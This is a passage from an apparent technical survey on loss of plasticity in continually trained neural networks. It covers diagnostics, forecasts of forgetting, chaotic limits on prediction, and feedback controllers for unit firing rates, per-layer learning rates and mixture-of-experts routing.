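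A reset improves performance only if the network gains more from fresh weights than it loses by having to relearn. The result therefore shows that lost plasticity was no longer what held the sparse networks back, though they may still have lost a little. Other measurements support this conclusion. The large dense networks gained dormant units and their gradients collapsed, while the sparse networks avoided both problems.

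When a full reset helps, it shows that the fault lay somewhere in the network's state, but not where. Dohare and colleagues point out that fresh weights have several useful properties: the units are diverse, few are saturated, and the weights are small. A reset also clears the optimiser's running averages, and in reinforcement learning it can undo overfitting to early experience. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

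The shed's dead network, with both weights at −1, shows how to narrow down a cause. Resetting both weights to 0.5 lets it learn again, but also halves the weight norm from 1.4 to 0.7, so the recovery could seem to prove that large weights were the problem. Two smaller changes test that explanation. Setting the weights to −0.5 gives the same norm as the reset, but the network still predicts 0 for every fruit and learns nothing. Setting them to +1 keeps the norm at 1.4, and the network learns. The cause was therefore the inactive unit, not the size of the weights.

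Repairs to large networks rarely change only one thing. When Dohare and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the weights stopped growing and the network kept more of its plasticity, but the share of dead units rose and the effective rank fell. The benefit of smaller weights must have been greater than the harm from the other two changes, but we can't tell from the experiment how large either was. One way to separate them is to keep the penalty and also revive the dead units. Farias and Jozefiak did this in their transformer by adding resets to weight decay. The loss fell further, which shows that the dead units had also been doing some harm.

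## Predicting the next failure

A repair deals with a failure that has already begun. To act earlier, engineers have to predict the next failure specifically enough that a result could prove them wrong. The packing shed's staff could write, "By the end of the cherry season, the network's average error on the stored tray of plums will exceed one week." This prediction includes a failure, a date and a threshold, so anyone with the tray can check it, whereas no result would contradict "The network may get worse at plums." Acting on the prediction may prevent the failure, so the staff have to let one copy of the network keep learning without intervention to test it.

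The staff have to choose the threshold before they see the result, or they can always pick one that makes the forecast count as correct. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) sets out a two-stage form for this purpose. Researchers describe the problem and the training data before they build a predictor, and record the details of the finished predictor before they test it. They may revise the first set of answers after training.

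A forecast should also be compared with a simple baseline. Accuracy usually falls over a long stream of tasks, so the number of tasks so far is enough to predict lower scores. In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) trained an image network on a stream of up to 3,000 pairs of ImageNet classes and compared five diagnostics, measured after each task, with the average accuracy on the next ten tasks. Once Cheng had subtracted what the task number alone predicts, the best diagnostic had a correlation of about 0.09 with what remained, which accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The share of dormant units had a correlation of 0.03. Some of the rest of the variation is noise that no diagnostic could predict, because some pairs of classes are easier than others.

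The best diagnostic was Cheng's own, the squared gradient norm on images of random shapes labeled with the network's predictions. It was slightly more useful for choosing which checkpoint of an electricity model to train further. Over 120 repetitions, it led to a final error of 0.1937, compared with 0.1952 for the usual method of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A short probe on the new task reduced the error to 0.1918 but required labels from that task.

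Finally, the test needs data that wasn't used to build the predictor. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports that an image's loss after five passes through the data predicted how fast a classifier would later forget that image, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45. The early loss and the forgetting rate came from the same training run, so a quirk of that run could have linked them. The researchers therefore took the early loss from one run and the forgetting rate from another with a different random seed. The correlations barely changed, ranging from 0.29 to 0.43.

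### High rank and no learning

Researchers need to agree on a measure of plasticity before they try to predict it. Some use the speed of learning, some the final score, and some the gap to a fresh network. Wang and colleagues used the *k*-step gain, described earlier with probes, which is the fraction by which a checkpoint's loss falls in *k* gradient steps on a given task. They proved that several of the usual diagnostics cannot reliably predict it.

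The counterexample works with four or more inputs. Suppose there are ten, one for each kind of fruit in the packing shed, and the network has to learn how each kind's shelf life differs from the average. Each input is 1 for its own fruit and 0 for the rest. Eight kinds are average, so their target is 0. The ninth keeps a week longer (+1) and the tenth a week less (−1). The checkpoint has one hidden unit for each of the first eight kinds, with an activation of 0.5 for its own fruit and 0 for the others. No unit responds to the ninth or tenth kind, and all the output weights are 0.

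The activations of this layer have eight equal singular values, so their effective rank is 8 out of a possible 10. The 99% energy ranks of the activations and the tangent kernel are also 8. The network looks healthy by these measures, but its gain is exactly 0 for any number of steps, learning rate and batch size. It predicts 0 for everything, which is correct for the first eight kinds, so they produce no correction. The other two produce an error, but every hidden unit is inactive for them, so no weights change. Wang and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all of the loss in a single step on the full data.

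If the task changes so that the first kind of fruit keeps a week longer than average, the second a week less, and the rest are average, the same checkpoint can learn it easily. Its rank hasn't changed, because rank depends only on the weights and inputs. A diagnostic that doesn't use the labels therefore has to give the same forecast for both tasks, and that forecast must be wrong for one of them.

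Wang and colleagues built a second counterexample, for classification, in which each example produces a correction but the corrections cancel when averaged over all the data. It is weaker than the first because training on small batches might still make progress, even though training on the full data is stuck. They describe both constructions as deliberately stylised. The theorems prove that high rank doesn't guarantee learning, but they don't show how often real networks end up in such a state.

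### Optimisation readiness

Their alternative uses the labels. Optimisation readiness is the product of the gradient strength *S* and reliability *R* described earlier:

$$\text{OR} = S \cdot R = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + V}$$

As before, *g* is the gradient, *L* the loss and *V* the variance of the batch gradients. With a strength of 8 on apples and a reliability of 1/4, the shed's fresh network would have a readiness of 2. In the ten-fruit example the gradient is zero, and so is the readiness.

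The measure comes with a guarantee for one step. Let β be a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, which for a smooth loss means the greatest curvature anywhere. If the learning rate η is below *R*/β, then

$$G^{(1)} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,\text{OR}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta\beta}{R}$$

For the shed's apples, β is 4 and there is no noise, so *R* is 1 and the readiness is 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, α is 0.4 and the formula gives a minimum gain of 0.48. The actual gain was 0.64.

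The condition on the learning rate is easy to break. Network C from the earlier example has a readiness of about 200, compared with 4 for network A. Yet C was the one that badly overshot at a learning rate of 0.1, which is about ten times its limit under the guarantee. High readiness is a good sign only if the steps are small enough for the curvature, which readiness does not measure.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a regression problem in which a single input bit flips every 1,000 examples, and on the stream of digits with shuffled pixels. They trained 20 small networks on each, saved a checkpoint every five tasks, and measured the gains on tasks the networks had not trained on. For each pair of checkpoints, they checked whether a diagnostic ranked the more trainable one higher, which guessing would do half the time.

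| Diagnostic | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of activations | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| 99% energy rank of activations | 68.9% | 69.4% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| 99% energy rank of tangent kernel | 76.5% | 77.9% | not computed | not computed |
| 99% energy rank of Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
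| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Readiness ranked first in every column, by a wide margin on the regression stream and a narrow one on the digits. The share of active units put most pairs of digit checkpoints in the wrong order, which is worse than chance. Some digit checkpoints had high readiness but barely learned.

Most of the advantage seems to come from using the labels at all. When Wang and colleagues tested the checkpoints trained on digits on pictures of clothing, readiness ranked 97.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the plain squared gradient norm and 88.9% for effective rank.

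The forecast is also very short-range. The gradient on a task nearly measures the next step on that task, and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 change a network little. The operator also needs labelled examples of the new task, though a few can be enough. On the regression stream, ten examples still gave the best ranking, but on the digits the accuracy dropped with small samples, sometimes below that of rank measures computed on the full set. Wang and colleagues compared readiness with other diagnostics but not with the age of the checkpoint, a simple predictor to which Cheng's diagnostics added little.

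### Does the past help?

Readiness uses only the current checkpoint. A record of the network's earlier training might improve the forecast, but someone would have to keep it for the whole run. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether the improvement would justify keeping the record.

The experiment put small networks through 42 training histories. Each history had 12 short tasks of 100 updates, followed by 400 updates on the same final task. In 12 histories the short tasks rotated among three, in 12 every task was new, and in 12 they alternated between close relatives of the final task and near opposites of it. The last six followed the rotating schedule, but the least active units were reset every 400 updates. These six were used only to check the probe.

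At four checkpoints during the final task, Hofmann and Mäder trained a copy of each network for 100 updates on a new task, with a fresh optimiser state, and recorded the average drop in loss:

$$Y = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}(L_0 - L_k)$$

The score averages over all the updates, so if two networks end at the same loss, the one that learned earlier scores higher. Each new task was similar to the final task, in conflict with it, or unrelated to anything in the history.

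Hofmann and Mäder then compared two models for predicting *Y*. The baseline used 748 measurements of the current checkpoint, including its losses, ranks, gradient norms and the effect of one trial update. The other model added a summary of the training history, consisting of at most four numbers. They decided in advance that adding the history had to cut the prediction error by at least 10%, with the lower end of a 90% interval for the reduction above zero.

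They had also decided that the probe must pass two checks before anyone interpreted the result, since an insensitive probe can't show that history is useless. To check repeatability, they measured the same checkpoints twice and required an intraclass correlation of at least 0.80, meaning that at least 80% of the variation came from real differences between checkpoints. As a positive control, they rescaled a quarter of the hidden units in the way that turns network A into network B, which leaves every answer unchanged but alters the response to training. The probe had to detect an effect of at least 0.25 standard deviations beyond the noise between repeats.

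It failed both the repeatability check and the control check. Repeatability was 0.996 for similar tasks and 0.964 for unrelated ones, but only 0.781 for conflicting ones, and the control produced an effect of 0.205. Hofmann and Mäder followed their own rules and recorded the hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected.

Hofmann and Mäder then wrote down a plan for a second stage before taking new measurements. With stronger rescaling, the effect grew steadily with the dose, from 0.208 to 0.684 to 1.447. Averaging three repeats for the conflicting tasks raised their repeatability to 0.940. The probe then passed, with two reservations. First, Hofmann and Mäder already knew the first prediction result when they planned this stage, though they did not change the predictions. Second, the new control averaged the response over 85 updates instead of 100, so it validated a slightly different version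 of the probe.

In the six histories with resets, the probe detected a reset very clearly straight after it happened, but not 100 or 200 updates later. A faint effect reappeared after 300 updates, and nobody has explained why. An engineer who waits too long before probing a repaired network may therefore find no trace of the repair.

Adding the history did not improve the predictions. On the test networks, it increased the prediction error by 21.4%, with an interval from an 8.1% decrease to a 91.9% increase. A more flexible model of the history did about as badly. It fitted the training histories better than the baseline did but new histories worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting. A simpler, fixed summary of the history increased the error by only 0.9%. The measurements of the current state did help. A reference model without them had an error of 3.36, compared with 1.33 for the baseline.

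The main weakness is that the test set had only six histories. The interval excludes the required 10%, but we can't learn much about networks in general by resampling six of them. Hofmann and Mäder calculate that detecting a true gain of 10% would take between 195 and 276 test histories. All the networks in a group also shared one sequence of tasks. The result is decent evidence against a large benefit in this setting, but little evidence for or against a small one.

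In a companion study, Hofmann and Mäder tried to forecast further ahead, predicting each training run's final error from its beginning. They trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 passes through the data (epochs). They then trained the forecasters on runs from 12 families and tested them on runs from the thirteenth. The simplest baseline was to assume that the final error would equal the current one.

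| Average forecast error | After 12 epochs | After 24 | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current error, taken as the forecast | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

Early in a run, after 12 epochs, predictions from the history beat those from the current error by 30%, but by 48 epochs the advantage had gone. The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. At 48 epochs, one history model beat the model of the latest measurements by 15%, enough to meet a target set in advance, but the latest-measurements model was by then worse than using the current error alone. A second target, improvement in at least 9 of the 13 families, was missed, with improvement in 8.

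Hofmann and Mäder suggest that both studies may have the same explanation, which is that history helps predict an outcome only until the current state reflects it. They formed this view after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, a careful probe of the present checkpoint would usually be enough for an operator to make short forecasts, and old training logs would be most useful early in a long run.

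In a smaller experiment, a network learned 100 classes of photographs one at a time, and several models predicted its accuracy and forgetting to within about one percentage point. These predictions took no skill because the results hardly varied. The network labelled almost everything as the newest class, so its accuracy was nearly always 100% on that class and zero on the old ones.

### Warning of forgetting without the old data

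The probes so far concern a system's ability to learn. An operator who has deleted the old data also wants to know whether the next task will damage old skills. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested a warning signal based on the order of training.

Suppose the shed's fresh network, with both weights at 0.5, takes one gradient step on apples and one on pears, at a learning rate of 0.1. With apples first, the weights end at 1.08 and 1.10. With pears first, they end at 1.18 and 1.08. The Lie bracket predicts this difference from the gradients *g* and Hessians *H* of the two tasks:

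$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,[A,B], \qquad [A,B] = H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B$$

In this example, the bracket is (−10, 2). Multiplying it by η² = 0.01 gives (−0.10, 0.02), which is exactly the difference between the two pairs of weights. If the bracket is zero, the order of two small steps makes almost no difference.

A network trained on A last ends near its best performance on A, while one trained on B last still has whatever damage B did to that performance. The gap in performance on A between the two orders is therefore almost the same as the forgetting of A. Kwapong confirmed this with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, and notes that it is nearly true by construction. It was much less obvious whether a formula for two small steps could predict anything about hundreds of noisy ones.

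Kwapong saves a summary when task A ends so that he can still use the bracket after the data are gone. The summary holds the weights, the gradient, and the 20 directions in which the loss curves most sharply, with their curvatures. He uses it to estimate A's gradient wherever the weights move next, and computes the size of the bracket during the first 20 steps on task B, about 5% of the training. He compares this size with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which also needs no old data, and with retesting on the old data. Each figure below is a rank correlation with the final forgetting over 100 runs.

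| Forgetting | Signal | Digits | Clothing | Photo features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Stored bracket | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Slow | Consolidation penalty | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Slow | Retest on old data | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Fast | Stored bracket | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Fast | Consolidation penalty | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fast | Retest on old data | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Forgetting was slow when each task had its own output units, and it lowered accuracy by about 1% on average. In this setting, the bracket did at least as well as retesting on the old data, probably because the old skill has barely begun to fade after 20 steps. A retest then picks up mostly noise, while the bracket measures how fast the damage is building up.

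When all tasks shared the same two outputs, forgetting was fast, averaging 19% to 35%, and the bracket was no longer the best predictor. The weights moved so far in the first few steps that the saved summary no longer described the old task. A bracket computed with the old data still predicted forgetting fairly well. Kwapong tried to improve the stored version for the photo features by saving 50 or 100 directions instead of 20, but this raised the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.49. Combining the stored version with the consolidation penalty gave a correlation of 0.71, which was worse than the penalty alone.

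The bracket failed completely, with a correlation of −0.12, on a small image network that had only half learned the old task, at 78% accuracy. When a task is well learned, its loss is near the bottom of a basin, and damage comes mainly from curvature. The loss of a half-learned task still has a slope, and a step up that slope does damage that the bracket leaves out. The old task's leftover gradient was 94% as large as the new task's, compared with 4% to 7% for well-learned tasks. Operators can check this ratio in advance.

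Prediction was harder on longer streams. Over sequences of five tasks with slow forgetting, the bracket's correlations were 0.58 on digits, 0.27 on clothing and 0.68 on photo features. It beat the consolidation penalty on digits and photo features and roughly tied with it on clothing. A direct estimate of the rise in the old loss, computed from the same summary, did better than the bracket on digits (0.71) and clothing (0.57). On clothing, the bracket's correlation fell from 0.66 with a fresh summary to −0.50 with one that was four tasks old, though the last figure comes from only 20 cases. Refreshing the summary would probably help, but a proper refresh requires the old data.

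The summary also takes more storage than elastic weight consolidation, with 22 numbers per weight instead of 2. The bracket only ranks updates by the damage they are likely to do. Without a calibrated threshold, it can't yet be used to predict that accuracy on plums will fall below a given level, which is the kind of prediction the shed's staff wrote down.

Operators who have kept a test for an old skill can use a simpler method. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a short trial run of fine-tuning that measures the drop in accuracy on a fixed, unrelated task. It reports that this early drop predicts later damage well. The method might fail in Kwapong's slow cases, where the early drop may be too small to measure in time.

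Short-range accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate long-range forecast. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) describes a simple slope-based model that was accurate locally but failed to predict what a language model would forget over a whole fine-tuning run. The researchers then made a more modest forecast, an upper limit on the probability of losing each fact. Every failure they observed involved a fact that met a warning condition calculable before the run.

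### Why long forecasts may fail

Better diagnostics might extend these forecasts. They might also run into a limit that no diagnostic can remove. In a system with sensitive dependence on its starting state, two almost identical states move apart exponentially. The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If a measurement has an error of δ₀ and the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful for roughly

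$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) applies this formula to forecasts of electricity demand and wind power. Suppose small differences in the packing shed doubled every season, and the staff could measure the starting state to within 0.01 weeks and accept an error of one week. The forecast would last 6.6 seasons. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision would add only 3.3 seasons.

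Pacchiardi and colleagues, who want evaluators to forecast the path of a learning system, regard this as a serious threat to their proposal. They think it plausible at all three levels of continual learning, because the operations that mix words in a prompt, manage a memory or update weights are all highly non-linear. Randomness in the system doesn't remove the problem. Users' reactions may reduce it by steering the system back to familiar behaviour, or worsen it by setting off new instability.

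Direct evidence comes from Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two copies of an image network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A hump in the loss means the networks have settled in different basins, and changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause this.

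This sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them just 0.5% of the way through training, and networks that had already trained on another task were far more stable than fresh ones. But on two language tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the longest pretraining was the least stable. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, so the formula for *T*, which assumes a fixed λ, can't simply be applied to network training.

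Kwok and colleagues trained the networks to similar performance, even though their weights had diverged. An engineer could therefore still have predicted a network's accuracy, but not which basin it would end in, and perhaps not its answers to individual questions. The experiment covered only single training runs and one round of fine-tuning, and networks trained on a stream of hundreds of tasks could behave differently.

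A second obstacle is that some systems can settle into several different states, which mathematicians call attractors. The shed's network is a simple example. Training on apples leads to the correct 4 weeks from any starting weights with a positive total, but if the total is negative, training never changes the network. Even a tiny difference in the starting total can therefore change the outcome, since 0.001 leads to 4 weeks and −0.001 stays at 0. If the staff always start their trials from weights of 0.5, they will never discover that the network can get stuck, however many trials they run.

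Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system can have either of the two obstacles without the other. One pair of diverging paths is enough to prove sensitive dependence, and one path to an unexpected state is enough to prove that another attractor exists, but no number of well-behaved trials can rule out either. An attacker can look for the inputs that the trials missed, and the resulting behaviour may last long after the attack ends.

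They suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. One way is to use contractive updates, which bring any two states closer together when both receive the same input *x*:

$$\lVert F(z,x) - F(z',x)\rVert \le c\,\lVert z - z'\rVert, \qquad c < 1$$

With *c* = 0.9, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.35 or less after ten updates, so an error in measuring the starting state soon has little effect. But differences due to past experience shrink too, so a system that was contractive in every part would gradually forget anything that its recent inputs didn't repeat. Continual learning is supposed to avoid that failure, so contraction seems better suited to some parts of a system than to all of it.

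Another choice is what drives the system to explore. A system that seeks novelty reaches states that evaluators would otherwise never see, but it becomes more sensitive to small differences. One that avoids surprises is steadier, but may settle into a state that is hard to leave. Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, in addition to the circuit breakers described earlier. If forecasts stay accurate for six seasons, for example, the shed could stop the network from building on more than six seasons of unchecked learning. These remedies are still proposals, and developers would have to adopt them voluntarily.

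## Controllers that correct a network during training

Some faults are regular enough for a fixed rule to correct them as they arise. A feedback controller is one such rule, which repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and makes a correction without human intervention. This section describes two controllers, one that adjusts how often each unit fires and one that adjusts the learning rate of each layer.

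### Holding each unit near a target

*Load Balancing Neurons* describes a controller that keeps ReLU units from going dead or firing all the time. It stores two numbers for each unit. The first is a running average of the firing rate, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every batch:

$$\bar\rho \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\rho + 0.01\,\rho$$

Here ρ is the fraction of the current batch on which the unit fired. The second number is an offset β, which starts at 0. The controller adds it to the unit's total before the ReLU, and then adjusts it:

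$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta + 0.001 & \text{if } \bar\rho < \rho_{\min}\\ \beta - 0.001 & \text{if } \bar\rho > \rho_{\max}\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A higher offset lifts more totals above zero, so the unit fires more often. The controller measures the firing rate after adding the offset, so each measurement includes the effect of earlier corrections. Gradient descent treats the offset as a constant.

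Suppose a unit fires on 20% of each batch and the target is 50%, which the researchers implement as a range of 49% to 51%.

| Batch | Running average | Offset after the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4970 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4940 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4911 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4882 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.4853 | 0.002 |

The correction is slow. If the unit's totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and its weights stay fixed, the offset has to reach about 0.84 before the unit fires half the time, which takes roughly 850 batches. The running average lags about 100 batches behind, so it is still near 46% at that point and the controller keeps raising the offset. The true rate peaks at about 53%, then falls back into the range and stays there. With a step of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the rate would peak at almost 70%.

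The argument for 50% comes from information theory. A unit's on-or-off state carries 1 bit of information if both states are equally common, 0.47 bits if the unit fires 10% of the time, and none if it never changes. For a whole network, the information in the pattern of active units is

$$H(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_i H(s_i) - TC(\mathbf{s})$$

where the last term measures redundancy. Two units that always fire together carry 1 bit each but still only 1 bit between them. The controller acts on the first term alone, so in principle it could produce a network full of well-balanced copies. The researchers estimated the redundancy and found that it did rise, but by much less than the first term. Their estimate counts only dependencies between pairs of units, so the true redundancy may be higher.

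### What the controller gained

The researchers tested the controller on Dohare and colleagues' two image streams. All the networks in this table used weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal across a batch to a standard average and spread. The figures are average accuracies near the end of the stream.

| Method | ImageNet pairs | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No further intervention | 88.8% | 74.4% |
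| ReDo | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| Continual backpropagation | 89.3% | 76.7% |
| New network at each stage | not tested | 76.6% |
| Controller, 5–95% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Controller, 40–60% | 89.5% | 77.7% |
| Controller, 50% | 89.8% | 78.0% |

On the ImageNet pairs, the controller added only one point. Batch normalisation and weight decay had already produced most of the improvement over a network with neither, which reached 79.0%. Some sequences of tasks are easier than others, and the resulting variation between runs would normally hide a one-point gain. The researchers therefore gave every method the same ten sequences and compared the results on each one. The controller helped on all ten. On CIFAR-100, the network with the controller scored 3.6 points higher than the same network without it, and 1.4 points higher than a new network trained from scratch at each stage.

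Narrower targets worked better on both streams. The step size mattered much less. On the ImageNet pairs, varying it from 0.0001 to 0.03 changed accuracy by at most 0.31 points, so the overshoot in the worked example may do little harm in practice. The controller also needs little memory. In the CIFAR-100 network, it added 7,808 stored numbers to about 11 million weights.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The researchers added the controller to agents that already used layer normalisation and trained them on six Atari games, with five runs per game. The controlled agents had the highest average score in four games and tied for it in the other two. But their lead over agents with layer normalisation alone was often small compared with the variation between runs. In *Phoenix*, for example, agents scored 7.4 times the human level with the controller and 6.3 times without it,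 with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6. The researchers switched the controller off in the part of the network that estimates how promising a situation is, because the agents did better without it there.

Measuring firing rates layer by layer also helped the researchers find a weakness in the design of the CIFAR-100 network. The second ReLU in each block had lopsided firing rates because some of its input bypassed the normalisation. Normalising that path raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% without a controller.

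### Other diagnostics on the same networks

The researchers computed several older diagnostics on the same two streams, and the results were unfavorable for most of them. ReDo resets dormant units, yet on CIFAR-100 it left 62.3% of units dormant, compared with 50.0% in the network with no repair, and had the lowest accuracy of any method tested.

Across eight methods on CIFAR-100, the networks with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights (rank correlation −0.95), contrary to the usual account that weights grow as networks lose plasticity. All eight methods used the same weight decay, so small weights were mainly a sign of dead units. On the ImageNet pairs, weight size differed mainly between networks with and without batch normalisation.

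Effective rank was informative only on the ImageNet pairs, where it was 92 for the untreated network and between 257 and 333 for those with batch normalisation and weight decay. On CIFAR-100 it gave no consistent order. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, followed dormancy closely on CIFAR-100 but not on the ImageNet pairs.

The researchers conclude that firing rates are the more dependable diagnostic because they were informative on both streams. But the comparison slightly favors firing rates. The researchers judged them from plots of the whole distribution, and judged each of the other diagnostics by how well a single number ranked the methods.

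### Keeping each layer's steps below a limit

The second controller adjusts learning rates. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the steps can grow as gradients shrink, even at a constant learning rate. Baveja and colleagues call the resulting multiplier the effective step. In their network with weight decay, the effective step drifted upward from task to task. Their scheduler calculates a limit for each layer and lowers that layer's learning rate when its effective step gets too close to the limit.

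The calculation starts from a condition under which a step of size α lowers the loss on average:

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/B}$$

Here *g* is the gradient, *L* is a bound on the curvature, σ² is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and *B* is the batch size. The second fraction is the gradient reliability described earlier. Baveja and colleagues simplify this to a ratio of signal to noise:

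$$\alpha_g^{\star} = \frac{B\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

They then treat the volatility of the sharpness as extra noise, which lowers the limit:

$$\tilde\alpha^{\star} = \frac{B\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 + \beta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Vol}}$$

In this formula, β is a setting between 0 and 1. For a layer with a batch size of 256, a variance of 256 and a squared gradient norm of 1, the limit from noise alone is 1. With a volatility of 64 and β = 1, the limit falls to 256/320 = 0.8.

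The scheduler checks each layer every 40 training steps. If the effective step exceeds 80% of the limit, it cools the layer by multiplying its learning rate by 0.99. In the example, the threshold is 0.64, so the scheduler would cut the learning rate of a layer with an effective step of 0.7 from 0.001 to 0.00099. During the first 30% of training, the scheduler also warms any layer that is far below its limit by multiplying its learning rate by 1.01. Halving a learning rate takes 69 cuts in a row, or 2,760 training steps, which is about 13% of one task in the experiments.

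Staying below the limit does not guarantee progress. The simplification loosened the limit by removing a term from the denominator, and it also removed the factor 2/*L*. A sharply curved layer can therefore stay within the limit and still overshoot. The volatility term compensates for this only if the sharpness is also unstable.

Baveja and colleagues tested the scheduler on their stream of 40 random-label tasks, with 21,000 digit images and three runs per setting. With weight decay, ordinary training fell to chance, while the scheduled network reached about 50% accuracy and was still improving. In a second network, each unit passed on both the positive and the negative part of its signal. Neither ordinary training nor a version with a reset at every task did much better than chance on this network, but with the scheduler it again reached about 50%. A third network used the regulariser that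 keeps weights close to their original distribution. Its accuracy declined only slightly without the scheduler and reached about 65% with it.

These are large improvements, but a network at 50% accuracy still gets half of its training images wrong. Baveja and colleagues also tested task lengths of 100, 250 and 500 passes through the data, and report that the scheduler kept the networks trainable on longer tasks.

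With weight decay, the scheduler's learning rates fell sharply at the start and then leveled off far below the initial 0.001. An engineer could set that schedule by hand. Comparing the scheduler with a hand-set schedule of the same shape would show how much the measurements contribute beyond a lower learning rate.

### Only one of them makes a prediction

The firing-rate controller only regulates. It holds a number within a range and makes no statement about future accuracy, so no later result can prove it wrong. (The theory that 50% is the best target can be wrong, but the controller would run in the same way with any target.)

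The scheduler's limit implies that a network whose layers keep exceeding it will learn less well. Baveja and colleagues tested this without the scheduler by comparing the accuracy on each task with the share of training steps at which at least one layer was over its limit. This measure, which combines noise and volatility, tracked accuracy more consistently than either one alone.

The test was fairly lenient because Baveja and colleagues rescaled the predicted curve to fit the range of the real one, so they tested the shape and timing of the decline but not its size. The share of steps over the limit also comes from the same training whose result it is meant to predict, which makes it closer to a diagnosis than an early warning.

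*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) predicts more precisely that the loss will jump when the curvature, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. This threshold predicted spikes accurately in a one-dimensional test. In a network with many directions, the loss may keep falling in some while an instability builds up in another, so the timing of a spike is harder to predict.

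### Delay, noise and overshoot

Every controller acts on a measurement that is somewhat out of date and noisy. Large language models provide the best evidence on how much this matters, because many of them use almost the same rule as the firing-rate controller. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Without correction, the router may overuse some experts and leave others untrained. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives each expert an offset that rises by a fixed step if it received too few tokens in the last batch and falls if it received too many.

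In a model with 1 billion parameters, a step of 0.0001 changed the offsets too slowly and left the experts unbalanced early in training. A step of 0.01 made the offsets fluctuate late in training, which also worsened the balance. A step of 0.001 worked well throughout.

A controller with a constant step did not work everywhere. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters and warns that routing can become unstable late in large-scale training. The engineers suspected that a constant step does harm once the routing has settled, because unusual batches keep disturbing it. They kept the step at 0.001 for a short initial period, then gradually reduced it to 0, which made routing much more stable. By the end of the run, the busiest expert received only 1.04 times its fair share. This remedy suits a training run with a planned end, but in a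 network that has to keep learning, a controller whose step is 0 can't respond to later changes in the data.

A step proportional to the error avoids that problem because it shrinks near the target and grows again after a disturbance. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which describes a model of brain scans, reports that the fixed step did not keep the model's experts balanced. The researchers replaced it with a proportional step and capped the size of the offsets.

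The theoretical guarantee for fixed steps depends on conditions that aren't met in practice. In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2025) prove that once an expert's load is close to its target it stays close, provided the router's scores don't change and the step is small enough. For a layer with 64 experts, "close" means within 63 tokens of the target, which was about 24,600 tokens in their experiments. But the step has to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' preferences for one expert over another. With about 262,000 tokens in a batch, the step would have to be below 0.000004, far smaller than the 0.001 used in practice. The router's scores also change throughout training.

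Noise can bias a controller as well as make it jittery. In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) studied rules that set the learning rate from the measured curvature. The curvature of a small batch can be higher or lower than that of the full data, and the best setting of their own rule changed with the batch size. Averaging the measurements over time reduced this dependence but added delay.

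### Two controllers on one quantity

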